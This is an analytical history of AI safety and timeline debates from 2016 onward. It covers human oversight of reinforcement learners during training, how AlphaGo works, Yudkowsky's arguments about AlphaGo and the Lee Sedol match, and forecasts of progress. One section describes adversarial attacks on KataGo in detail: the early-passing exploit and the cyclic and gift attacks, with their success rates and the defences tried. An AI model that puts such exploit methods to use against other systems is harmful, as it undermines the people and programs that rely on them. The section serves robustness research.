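A supervisor who can interrupt an agent safely still has to be watching at the right moment. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied how much watching that takes. Three of the four researchers, including Owain Evans, were at Oxford. They worked with model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no model for predicting the results of its actions. DQN is of this type. Such an agent learns that an action is disastrous by taking it, which does no harm in Breakout but would be unacceptable in a hospital. They argue that, for the time being, the only way to prevent every catastrophe during training was to have a person ready to intervene.

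DQN played each game for the equivalent of 38 days, so a person would need about 900 hours to watch all of it at normal speed. Saunders and colleagues had a person oversee a deep reinforcement learning agent on Atari games for only four hours. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions, so that it could take over intervening.

When the catastrophes were simple, the scheme prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which they tested for comparison, failed because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. This is a particular problem for safety, since an agent that has learned to avoid a disaster stops seeing examples of it.

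Saunders and colleagues also estimated how their implementation would fare in more challenging environments, and concluded that it would not scale because it would take an infeasible amount of human labour. If a disaster becomes possible once in 1,000 hours of play, for instance, a person has to watch for about 1,000 hours to supply one example of stopping it. Their success on Atari is therefore best taken as a demonstration on an easy case. They list extensions the scheme would need before anyone could train agents in harder environments without a catastrophe.

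### Research changed more visibly than forecasts

FHI (2017) reported in its second-quarter update that Armstrong was collaborating with DeepMind researchers, the philosopher Toby Ord was still working with the company on AI safety, and Jan Leike was an FHI research associate while employed at DeepMind. Saunders and Sastry had joined as interns to work on preventing catastrophes during training. FHI was looking for more interns with a machine learning background, and said it would probably spend extra money on machine learning, technical safety and AI strategy.

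The same update reports work on timelines but no new FHI forecast. Ord had run a forecasting exercise, and Owen Cotton-Barratt had organised a workshop on how to respond if AI capabilities grew much faster than the median expectation. Evans and Katja Grace had helped to survey hundreds of machine-learning researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level AI within 45 years. This work suggests that FHI took early dates seriously enough to plan for them, but none of it is a statement by Bostrom, Armstrong or Sandberg that their own probabilities had changed.

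The case for a change in research is stronger, though AlphaGo probably did not start it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* came out only three months after the match with Lee, so Orseau and Armstrong had almost certainly begun it earlier, and a LessWrong commenter had mentioned talks between FHI and DeepMind in January 2014. Both papers deal with the kind of learning behind DQN, and neither depends on Go. FHI researchers had begun to treat reinforcement learning agents as worth making safe, a practical judgement about architecture even if nobody there announced it as one. That judgement required less confidence than a forecast. Bostrom had left open which methods would lead to AGI, and an institute that shared his uncertainty could reasonably have some of its people work on the methods that were succeeding, while Armstrong and Orseau also proved theorems about a learner nobody could build.

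## The AlphaGo paper of January 2016 and Yudkowsky's warning

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the program was a sign that AGI might be near. His argument depended as much on how AlphaGo played as on its winning.

### How AlphaGo works

A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches with a human-written formula based largely on which pieces are left. This works badly in Go, where a player has far more moves to choose from and no simple count shows who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver et al., 2016), published in *Nature*, describes how AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network instead. Given a board position, a policy network assigns each possible move a probability, and a value network estimates the chance of winning.

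DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate people, using about 29 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. For each position, training raised the probability of the move that the human player had made. In *[Link] AlphaGo*, a LessWrong thread that opened the same day, readers of the paper counted 340 million training steps of 16 positions each. That is about 5.4 billion positions in all, so the network saw each one nearly 200 times. This stage took three weeks.

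The next stage, self-play, took only a day. DeepMind started with the imitating network and had it play about 1.3 million games against its own earlier versions. After a win, training made every move the network had chosen in that game more likely, and after a loss, less likely. The rule is crude, because a winning game can contain terrible moves. But bad moves turn up more often in losses than in wins, so over a million games they tend to become less likely.

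The improved policy network then played itself again to produce training data for the value network. Silver and colleagues took only one position from each of 30 million games, together with the game's result. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same result, so a network trained on whole games could memorise results instead of learning to evaluate positions. Training the value network took another week.

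During a match, AlphaGo uses these networks to guide Monte Carlo tree search. It explores one line of play at a time from the current position. At each point along the line it picks the move a with the highest score, which in simplified form is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result so far of the lines that included this move, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The number c sets how strongly the search favours likely moves it has rarely tried.

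Suppose c is 1 and AlphaGo is comparing two moves. It has tried the first nine times, with an average result of 0.50, and the policy network gives that move a probability of 0.5. Its score is 0.50 + 0.5/10 = 0.55. AlphaGo has tried the second move once, with a result of 0.45, and its probability is 0.3. Its score is 0.45 + 0.3/2 = 0.60, so AlphaGo tries the second move next. If the result is 0.35, the second move's average drops to 0.40 and its score to 0.40 + 0.3/3 = 0.50, and the search returns to the first move. A move with a probability of 0.001 may never be tried, which is how the policy network keeps AlphaGo from examining hundreds of pointless moves.

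When a line reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores that position with the value network. It also plays the game quickly to the end, using a much simpler program to pick the moves, and averages the result with the network's score. It then updates Q for every move along the line and starts another line. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The search takes its probabilities from the network that imitates people, even though the network trained through self-play is the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this works better because people consider a wider range of promising moves. Self-play therefore affects the finished program only through the value network. One LessWrong commenter noted that AlphaGo played better than any other Go program even without the value network, and concluded that the human games mattered more than self-play.

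AlphaGo beat Fan Hui five games to none. They played behind closed doors between 5 and 9 October 2015, according to *Game Over* (2016), a discussion on the computer-go mailing list. No program had previously beaten a professional under regular tournament conditions, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* notes. AlphaGo also won 99.8% of its games against other programs. Without any search, its networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games.

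The match was less conclusive than the headlines suggested. Fan was the European champion, but a critic quoted by one LessWrong user said he ranked only 633rd in the world. Fan and AlphaGo also played five fast games, and AlphaGo won only three of them, according to course notes from the University of Alberta.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky began with two things that he did not consider signs of a short timeline. One was the 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's program Deep Blue, and the other was robotic cars. AlphaGo, he wrote, was such a sign. His reasons amount to this argument:

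1. Chess-style search has great difficulty with Go.
2. Human masters play Go intuitively, and they can do so because the learning algorithm of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, generalises well.
3. A neural program has now beaten a professional, and one network architecture had already learned to play many old computer games.
4. Neural algorithms may therefore be starting to generalise well in the way the cortex does.
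5. If so, human intelligence is not that complicated, current algorithms have reached some of its foundations, and the time left before AGI may be short.

AlphaGo's success alarmed Yudkowsky because of what it implied about "the general background settings of the computational universe", meaning roughly how hard intelligence is to produce by any method. It suggested that producing intelligence might be easier than expected. It did not indicate, he wrote, that deep learning in particular would be "the Game Over algorithm", the one that produces AGI.

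In the post, Yudkowsky publicly moved his timelines earlier, but he gave no probability or year, and his old range of one to ten decades was wide enough to accommodate almost any change. He added that he had previously told people in private that a neural program playing Go far above trend would be a warning sign, though nobody outside those conversations can check this. If he did, he chose the sign before he saw the result, which would make it less likely that he was reading his existing fears into the news. He took the claim that AlphaGo was a decade ahead of trend from the paper.

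Yudkowsky also said the next sign might be a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs. They would still be below human level, but they would do things people had considered impossibly difficult for AI. This was more useful than the private warning because he made it publicly and in advance. It's still rather vague, since people could disagree about what had seemed impossible.

On 14 September 2016 Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Facebook. He found it amazing that neural networks worked at all, and terrifying that people could supply enough computing power to make the training methods work. He said that AlphaGo's existence was still "blowing my mind", and compared it to watching "a trillion spiders with the intelligence of earthworms" use tissue paper to build nuclear weapons.

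The comparison helps explain how Yudkowsky could change his mind about timelines while saying so little in favour of deep learning. In 2008 he had compared the early faith in neural networks to alchemy, and he still seems to have thought the methods were clumsy and succeeded through an enormous amount of computation. If clumsy methods could get this far, better ones might reach AGI sooner than he had expected. But clumsy methods might also reach AGI themselves, given even more computing power. He did not discuss that possibility in either post, although it would have mattered a great deal to MIRI, whose research assumed that people could understand an advanced system's reasoning.

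### Is each premise true?

The first premise is true of chess-style search but not of search in general. Monte Carlo tree search had already raised Go programs to the level of strong amateurs. In the blog post *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that people had known for a decade that the method was unusually effective in Go. He was therefore unsure that AlphaGo's algorithm would extend even to board games where tree search works less well. *go google go* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, guessed that the approach would "fail miserably for Chess". That was a reasonable worry in early 2016, but it proved wrong in December 2017, when AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program of the same family, beat a leading chess program. Even so, success at chess didn't show that the approach would work beyond board games.

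Few people disputed that Go players rely on intuition. Hassabis wrote on the day of the announcement that people play the game "primarily through intuition and feel", and a column in Quanta Magazine credited AlphaGo's developers with capturing something very like an intuitive sense of the board. The second premise is weakest where it connects intuition to generality. People use the same brain for Go as for noughts and crosses, so using a general ability to play a game does not show that the game requires one. Strong chess players also have a feel for a good position, and Deep Blue beat them without it.

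A LessWrong commenter made the same objection more broadly, writing that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much". When programs first beat professionals at chess, people could have said that combinatorial search was the foundation of intelligence and that AGI needed only better heuristics, since Go players did not use a different cortical algorithm from chess players. They could have repeated the argument when Go programs reached advanced amateur level, since professionals and amateurs have the same kind of brain, but neither advance had led to AGI.

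This is a good objection to an argument based only on who won, but Yudkowsky's was based partly on method, as another commenter pointed out. Deep Blue's designers supplied its scoring rules, while AlphaGo learned to judge positions from examples, so he could consistently treat AlphaGo, but not Deep Blue, as a sign that advanced AI was closer. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, is a harder case for him. Ilya Shpitser, a machine learning researcher who was sceptical of MIRI, mentioned it in the thread. It too was a neural network that learned by self-play, and it played at roughly the level of the world's best players. Anyone who had applied Yudkowsky's reasoning to it would have shortened their timeline, but the same method then disappointed on chess and Go. He could reply that Go is much harder than backgammon and that the Atari results made AlphaGo part of a series of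 successes. Those differences make AlphaGo stronger evidence than TD-Gammon, but of much the same kind.

Critics of the third premise accepted that a neural program had beaten a professional, but thought Go was an easy case. The user RaelwayScot argued that the hard problems of learning from reward hardly arise in Go. Both players see the whole board, the same move always has the same effect, and every game ends with a clear result that the program can use to judge all its moves. The program can also generate as much data as it needs by playing itself. Most real-life problems lack these features. Another commenter asked whether training data from the 1950s would still be relevant to the American economy, and a third said that automated theorem proving, which would otherwise suit AlphaGo's approach, had no comparable stock of data.

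A defender of the result replied that people need a lot of data too. The commenter estimated that by the age of 30, a top professional has practiced for some 40,000 hours and seen between 100,000 and a million games, containing 20 to 200 million positions. AlphaGo trained on 29 million positions from human games, which is within that range. Others thought the estimate was too high, since even 100,000 games over ten years would be 27 a day.

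More importantly, the comparison is unfair to people because it covers only the stage in which AlphaGo imitated them. Training the value network alone required 30 million more games, which would take someone playing ten games a day more than 8,000 years. AlphaGo finished training in about a month because computers are fast, not because it learned efficiently, and speed helps much less with tasks that nobody can simulate.

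Later work somewhat weakened the objection from perfect information. The LessWrong user danield pointed others to a 2019 paper on MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with tree search and a learned model, so it does not need a perfect simulator. MuZero still learned from games, where failure does no harm and the program can always try again.

The fourth premise is the most important, because it extends the argument from Go to intelligence in general. A commenter whose reasoning was close to Cannell's 2015 essay defended it on theoretical grounds. The commenter argued that strong Go play needs both slow learning from a huge amount of experience, which AlphaGo does with deep networks, and fast reasoning about what to do next, which it does with tree search. Generalising this combination, the commenter thought, would "rather obviously" give a practical approximation of AIXI.

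AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is one version of the ideal Bayesian agent that Bostrom had described. Its possible worlds are the computer programs that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight. In the commenter's view, deep learning stands in for AIXI's search through programs, and tree search stands in for its choice of actions.

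The critic who had said that Yudkowsky's argument proved too much was unimpressed. A neural network can in principle represent any computation, the critic argued, but so can a blind search through all possible C programs, and nobody expects that to find an AGI in a reasonable time. How well a system approximates AIXI with available computing power matters more than whether it does so in theory. The critic also listed things that people could do and neural networks then could not, such as learning from a single example or coping with a changing environment.

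The defender also argued from biology that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision as for most other cognition, so going from superhuman vision to superhuman Go suggested that superhuman performance at everything was getting near. The critic replied that a laptop uses the same circuitry for a spreadsheet as for a video game. The defender accepted the analogy, because finding out that a machine is a universal computer is a big discovery. Both were partly right, since a general-purpose circuit is evidence that one design can do many things, but someone still has to work out what to run on it.

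Yudkowsky's word "generalise" also covers two abilities. A learning method generalises if people can use it on many tasks, training it afresh each time, while a trained system generalises if it can apply what it learned on one task to another. The Atari and AlphaGo results were evidence only of the first, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game and then built a rather different system for Go. People manage the second all the time, and Goertzel had asked to see it a year earlier. The evidence for the fourth premise was therefore weaker than it sounds, though this does not refute the premise, since Yudkowsky wrote only that the results "may indicate" such a development.

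Even if all four are true, inferring short timelines from them requires some idea of what is still missing. One commenter thought AlphaGo was a significant step if AGI would depend mainly on large, fast neural networks, but probably not much of one if AGI required an undiscovered "master algorithm". How much AlphaGo should change someone's timelines therefore depended on their view of AGI's architecture, and Yudkowsky had declined to commit himself to one. Another commenter thought AlphaGo was no stronger a sign of near-term AI than Google's success at image recognition in 2012. Someone who had already updated their timelines after that result could reasonably change them little after AlphaGo.

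Shpitser himself answered that AlphaGo should move his beliefs "very little in a sooner direction", and he expected AGI fairly far in the future. He was more interested in self-driving cars, which Yudkowsky had dismissed as a sign. He considered Go a toy problem because it avoids hardware, law and the physical world. He thought people should worry about money and talent going into systems that have to deal with all three.

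Shpitser also worried that people on LessWrong were changing their minds because Yudkowsky had written something on Facebook, while MIRI depended on donations from people who shared its fears. Another user replied that Yudkowsky had made a good argument, which readers were taking into account, and pointed out that the site had upvoted criticisms of him. We can't tell from the thread who was right, because few people in it gave a probability before or after Yudkowsky's post. When one user asked Shpitser for the years by which he expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, he did not give any.

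### The fire alarm essay

In October 2017 Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo again in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay addressed to people who wanted to wait for a clear signal before working on AI safety. He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students answer a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky attributes this to everyone trying to look calm while checking whether anyone else was worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because they know that everybody has heard it and nobody will think them foolish.

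Yudkowsky argues that no event short of AGI itself will do the same for AI. He says experts are bad at noticing that a breakthrough is close, even when it will be their own. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also describes a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers. The stories are memorable but hand-picked, and he concedes that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right.

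In the essay, Yudkowsky raises his own version of the objection that his AlphaGo argument proves too much. He writes that the first impressive tasks AI accomplishes will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. That is why the main lesson of Deep Blue was that chess was possible without methods that generalise. He thought AlphaGo was different because it looked like the application of fairly general techniques to Go. He says he "updated significantly" towards thinking that the cortex's general learning ability was less impressive, and easier to match with a great deal of training and hardware, than he had thought. This agrees with the 2016 post but states his change of mind more explicitly. He also calls it obvious that AlphaGo's method does not scale to AGI, which is consistent with the post too.

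In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that AGI might arrive soon. In his 2017 essay he allowed that, if we could observe a thousand Earths, a computer winning at Go might turn out to be a reliable ten-year warning of AGI, but he added that neither he nor the reader knew that. These positions are compatible, because in the essay's terms AlphaGo could be smoke without being a fire alarm. A person might raise their probability of AGI within ten years from 10% to 20% because of AlphaGo, still think it will probably take longer, and expect other people to dispute the evidence.

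The two texts are harder to reconcile on whether future breakthroughs would be useful evidence about timelines. In 2016 Yudkowsky named machine programming as the next thing to watch. In 2017 he wrote that after the next breakthrough we would be in "pretty much the same epistemic state as before", because we still would not know how many more were needed. But if AlphaGo changed his beliefs significantly, another result like it should be able to do the same. Perhaps he meant only that nobody could name a date, which is a more defensible claim. He did allow that a new slump in AI research would suggest longer timelines, so he was not saying that evidence could only point one way.

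## The match against Lee Sedol and the lessons drawn from it

Lee Sedol played AlphaGo five times in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 and lost four of the games. Because Lee was a top player, critics could not discount the result as they could AlphaGo's earlier win over Fan Hui, who was far weaker.

### The five games

AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games. On 12 March, Aja Huang of DeepMind replied to van de Wiel's *Congratulations to AlphaGo* (2016) on the computer-go mailing list, thanking everyone and pointing out that two games remained. Lee won the fourth game the next day, and AlphaGo won the fifth.

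Professionals had trouble telling who was ahead. In the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a user who had watched the first game thought that Michael Redmond, a professional Go player commentating on the match, had expected Lee to win comfortably until shortly before Lee resigned.

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. Fan Hui, who had been working with DeepMind since his own defeat, said, "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move." The remark opens *Another one bites the dust* (2016), a post on the community site MetaFilter.

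In the fourth game Lee found an unexpected move of his own, move 78, in the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied badly, did not detect that it was losing until several moves later, and then played a series of moves that looked senseless. DeepMind's team said it would have to analyse the game back in London, so LessWrong users offered their own explanations. One recalled that AlphaGo had given Lee's move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so its search had probably never examined it. Another replied that this could explain a mistake on move 77, which allowed Lee's move, but not one on move 79, after Lee had played it. Others suggested that a program trained against itself had seen too few human mistakes, or that a program not designed to minimise its losing margin will take risks when it is behind. Stronger players in the thread answered that some of the moves would not have helped against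 any opponent.

LessWrong users also tried to estimate AlphaGo's strength from the results. After two games one user put Lee's chance of winning the match at about 5%. The same figure follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the chance of winning the next game at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s wins in n games. With no wins in two games, Lee had a 1/4 chance in the third. If he won that, he had 2/5 in the fourth, and then 1/2 in the fifth:

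1/4 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/20

After Lee's third loss, the rule still gave him a 1/5 chance of winning game 4, so his win was not very surprising to anyone who looked only at the scores. It surprised people who had drawn stronger conclusions from the way AlphaGo played. One had thought the odds were 20 to 1 against Lee. Another had guessed that AlphaGo's Elo rating was above 4,000, high enough to beat the best human players 99% of the time. Elo ratings measure strength, and the gap between two players' ratings gives their expected score. After game 4, this user lowered the estimate to between 3,600 and 3,800. A third still thought AlphaGo was better than Lee, but wrote that its competence "can still be measured on a human scale".

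### Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky wrote a long Facebook essay after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. The Future of Life Institute republished it on 15 March as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016). He argued that AlphaGo probably far outclassed Lee, and that the games had looked close only because people judged them by the wrong measure.

AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, so a win by half a point counts for as much as a win by 50. In a hypothetical late-game position, it would choose a move that is sure to win by half a point over one that wins by 20 points nine times in ten and otherwise loses by 5.

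| Move | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.5 points |
| Ambitious | 90% | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5 points |

AlphaGo plays the cautious move, which ends Lee's last chance of winning. Its lead in territory shrinks, so a spectator who is counting territory thinks Lee is catching up.

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's lack of a visible lead as a small example of a problem in specifying goals. AlphaGo's goal did not include territory, so once the program was optimising hard enough, it no longer built up the lead that people expected from watching strong human players. He called this edge instantiation, meaning that the best solution to a stated problem often lies at an extreme and lacks features that people took for granted.

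His boldest claim was that observers cannot spot AlphaGo's mistakes. If a professional thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, he wrote, we should conclude that the professional has misjudged X or Y. He accepted that AlphaGo plays imperfectly, but compared its moves to share prices, which are often wrong, though an ordinary investor can't predict whether they are too high or too low. Similarly, a human observer's best estimate of AlphaGo's error on a given move should be zero, even though the actual error may be large.

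If that is right, it doesn't help to explain AlphaGo's moves by its habits or weaknesses. Yudkowsky suggested predicting AlphaGo as if it were a time machine that always outputs a move that leads to a win. He recommended the same approach for a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He also expected people to miss the point of a superior plan even when they could see all of it, just as someone in the 11th century would not understand a diagram of an air conditioner. People facing a smarter opponent may therefore not know they have lost until the end. He added that AlphaGo probably had no model of human players and was not deliberately hiding its strength.

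Yudkowsky also argued that AI passes quickly through the range of human ability, and joked that programs had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". DeepMind had fixed the date of the match in advance, so he thought it would have been a strange coincidence if AlphaGo had reached exactly Lee's level by then. During the first game, he had tweeted that he would be most surprised by a 3–2 result for either player.

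The 4–1 score agrees with his tweet but is weak evidence, because 37.5% of five-game matches between evenly matched players would end 4–1 or 5–0. How quickly programs crossed the human range also depends on where that range begins. They took about four years to get from Zen's strong amateur play in 2012 to AlphaGo's win. Yudkowsky also counted AlphaGo as evidence for his side of the foom debate with Hanson.

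### The correction after game 4

By the time the Future of Life Institute republished the essay, two days after Lee's win, Yudkowsky had added a note at the top warning that the way AlphaGo lost game 4 had "at least partially invalidated" what followed. Professionals had correctly identified AlphaGo's mistakes in that game.

Yudkowsky now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", playing many moves that only looked stupid and a few that really were. He used the name "Kasparov Window" for the range in which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still understand its flaws and sometimes beat it, and wrote that it might be wider than he had thought. He was also less sure that the close-looking games were a sign of great strength, since they might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search. He still thought that nobody could spot the mistakes of the best chess programs, which had been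 far beyond human players for years, and he left open whether AlphaGo's flaw was fundamental or superficial.

Yudkowsky's correction is a better example of a public update than his January post. He said which claim had failed and what evidence had changed his mind, and he did so within days, above the text he was correcting. The change concerned how a very capable system might fail, and he did not mention his timeline.

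He also admitted that MIRI had not tried to think through the "superhuman with bugs" case in much detail. One reason was that the details depend on how people build the system, so he had found nothing general to say. The other was that the case arises only if AGI improves itself little or not at all, and MIRI was "only just starting to turn our attention to those" scenarios. Presumably he expected that a system able to rewrite itself would remove its own bugs. A network that depends on people to retrain it might keep its bugs for a long time.

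### Attacks on KataGo

Yudkowsky expected the question to be settled in a few years, when Go programs would be clearly superhuman and free of bugs. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, seemed to be such a program. It learns by self-play, as DeepMind's later programs did, and became the strongest Go program available to the public.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned what works against KataGo and very little about playing Go well. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights.

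The first attack got KataGo to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. It worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, then trained the attacker again. In the new attack, which they call cyclic, the attacker places a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the attacker slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

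The attacking program loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, or steps of look-ahead, per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any person at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

People could use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he won 14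 of 15 games in one series. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

To try to fix the weakness, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo that had received over twice as much of this training. They also trained their own version over nine rounds, with attacker and defender taking turns to improve. The table gives results from both papers, except for the 27%, which comes from the research group's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

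| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more such training | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
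| December 2023, more such training | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, more such training | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more such training | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, and KataGo was above that in every row of the table. The defences have made the attacks less reliable when KataGo searches deeply. But training the new attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

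Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network, which is designed for images and grids, with a transformer, the type used in language models. The resulting program played just below superhuman level and also lost to cyclic attacks. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

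These results count heavily against Yudkowsky's original claim and support his correction. He had written that anyone who could predict a systematic difference between AlphaGo's moves and winning moves would have found a flaw in AlphaGo. People can make such a prediction about KataGo, because even a novice can learn to see that the ring is in danger. Outsiders can't run the same test on AlphaGo because DeepMind never released it. The nearest substitute is a replica of AlphaZero, and Wang and colleagues report that another team beat the replica in 65% of games when it used 800 visits.

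His claim holds up better for ordinary games. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Finding the cyclic attack took a purpose-built program and about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. A spectator who thinks a strong program has blundered is still probably wrong, but an opponent, human or program, who is free to search for strange positions is much more likely to find a real blunder.

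The attacks also bear on Yudkowsky's suggestion in January that neural programs might be starting to generalise as the human cortex does. People find the variants of the cyclic attack much alike and equally easy to stop, but a program that has learned to stop one still loses to the next. At least in Go, superhuman strength did not require the kind of generalisation that people find easy. This weakens the inference from AlphaGo's strength to human-like learning, though it provides little evidence about networks trained on more varied material.

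### What LessWrong users concluded about AGI

During the match, LessWrong users reacted more like sports fans than like people receiving bad news. One user was delighted to walk into a meetup and ask, for the first time in their life, who had been watching the big game. Much of *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* is about individual moves, and it also contains a long argument about whether MIRI should change course.

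Few people said what the match implied for AGI, and those who did disagreed. One wrote that AI research seemed "more incremental and predictable than we thought", and that a sudden foom in somebody's garage probably wasn't the main danger. Yudkowsky had drawn nearly the opposite lesson that week, that AI was entering a "jumpy unpredictable phase", because AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan to beating Lee in five months. Both views have some merit. A large company had produced AlphaGo by combining known methods, which makes the lone inventor less of a worry, but outsiders had still not expected it.

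Another user argued that AlphaGo's size made a foom harder, because a program that needs so much hardware can't easily copy itself or grow. The version that beat Fan ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Someone pointed out in reply that the networks themselves were probably no more than about 500 megabytes, and that anyone could rent 200 graphics processors for less than $1,000 a day. This undercuts the idea that size would contain such a program, but it doesn't show that the program could improve itself. Nothing in AlphaGo's design allowed it to redesign its own algorithm.

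In August 2016 a LessWrong user started a thread called *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI*. Hassabis had described the goal of building "an AI that can do everything a rat can do" in a talk that April, and the user thought he sounded as if he meant to do it soon. The user wrote that if DeepMind managed it within a couple of years, people should expect AGI much sooner than they had before. Such rapid progress, from below the level of a roundworm to that of a puzzle-solving mammal, would in the user's view be a kind of proof that general intelligence needs no mysterious missing ingredient.

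The user specified in advance the evidence for this claim about timelines, which was rare in these discussions, but the claim was still hard to test. The user gave no probability of success and no AGI date before or after, and nobody in the thread asked how to check that a program could do everything a rat can.

One commenter repeated the objection that DeepMind could generate unlimited data for Atari and Go, but not for most real problems. The user who had started the thread answered that DeepMind had since published systems that learn some tasks from a handful of examples. Another commenter suggested that networks could learn without labels from the internet's billions of hours of video and "libraries worth of text", then apply what they had learned to other tasks. This was the best forecast in the thread, since large language models later got most of their training in roughly this way.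 The objection was right about the methods behind Atari and AlphaGo, but it depended on later systems needing the same kind of data.

One user felt that nothing great had happened in machine learning in the six months since Lee's defeat, and that the field had slowed down. Others replied that six months is too short to judge by, and that the events outsiders notice may not be the ones that matter for timelines.

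## Whether AlphaGo came ahead of the trend

In January 2016, Yudkowsky warned that AGI might be near, arguing in part that AlphaGo had arrived at least ten years ahead of trend. A result on trend gives little reason to shorten a timeline, but someone who hadn't expected such a program until 2026 could reasonably wonder what else would come early.

### Where the ten-year figure came from

The abstract of *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* calls beating a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", but doesn't name anyone who thought so. Rémi Coulom was one person who did. He wrote Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial Go programs before AlphaGo, and spoke to Alan Levinovitz for a *Wired* article published on 12 May 2014 (American Go E-Journal, 2014). In the extracts in the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Coulom guesses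 "maybe ten years" and adds that he does not like to make predictions.

Silver and colleagues had reported what people thought. Yudkowsky changed the claim slightly, writing that AlphaGo had beaten the trend in computer Go by at least a decade. When Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated that trend in 2011, he concluded that programs would overtake people in four years, and they did so in five.

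Miles Brundage discusses Yamashita's forecast in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the Future of Life Institute published the day before the match with Lee began. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey expert opinion on computer Go, and some experts had disagreed with Coulom. In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Another expert, Alex Champandard, said that game-AI specialists at a gathering around that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress.

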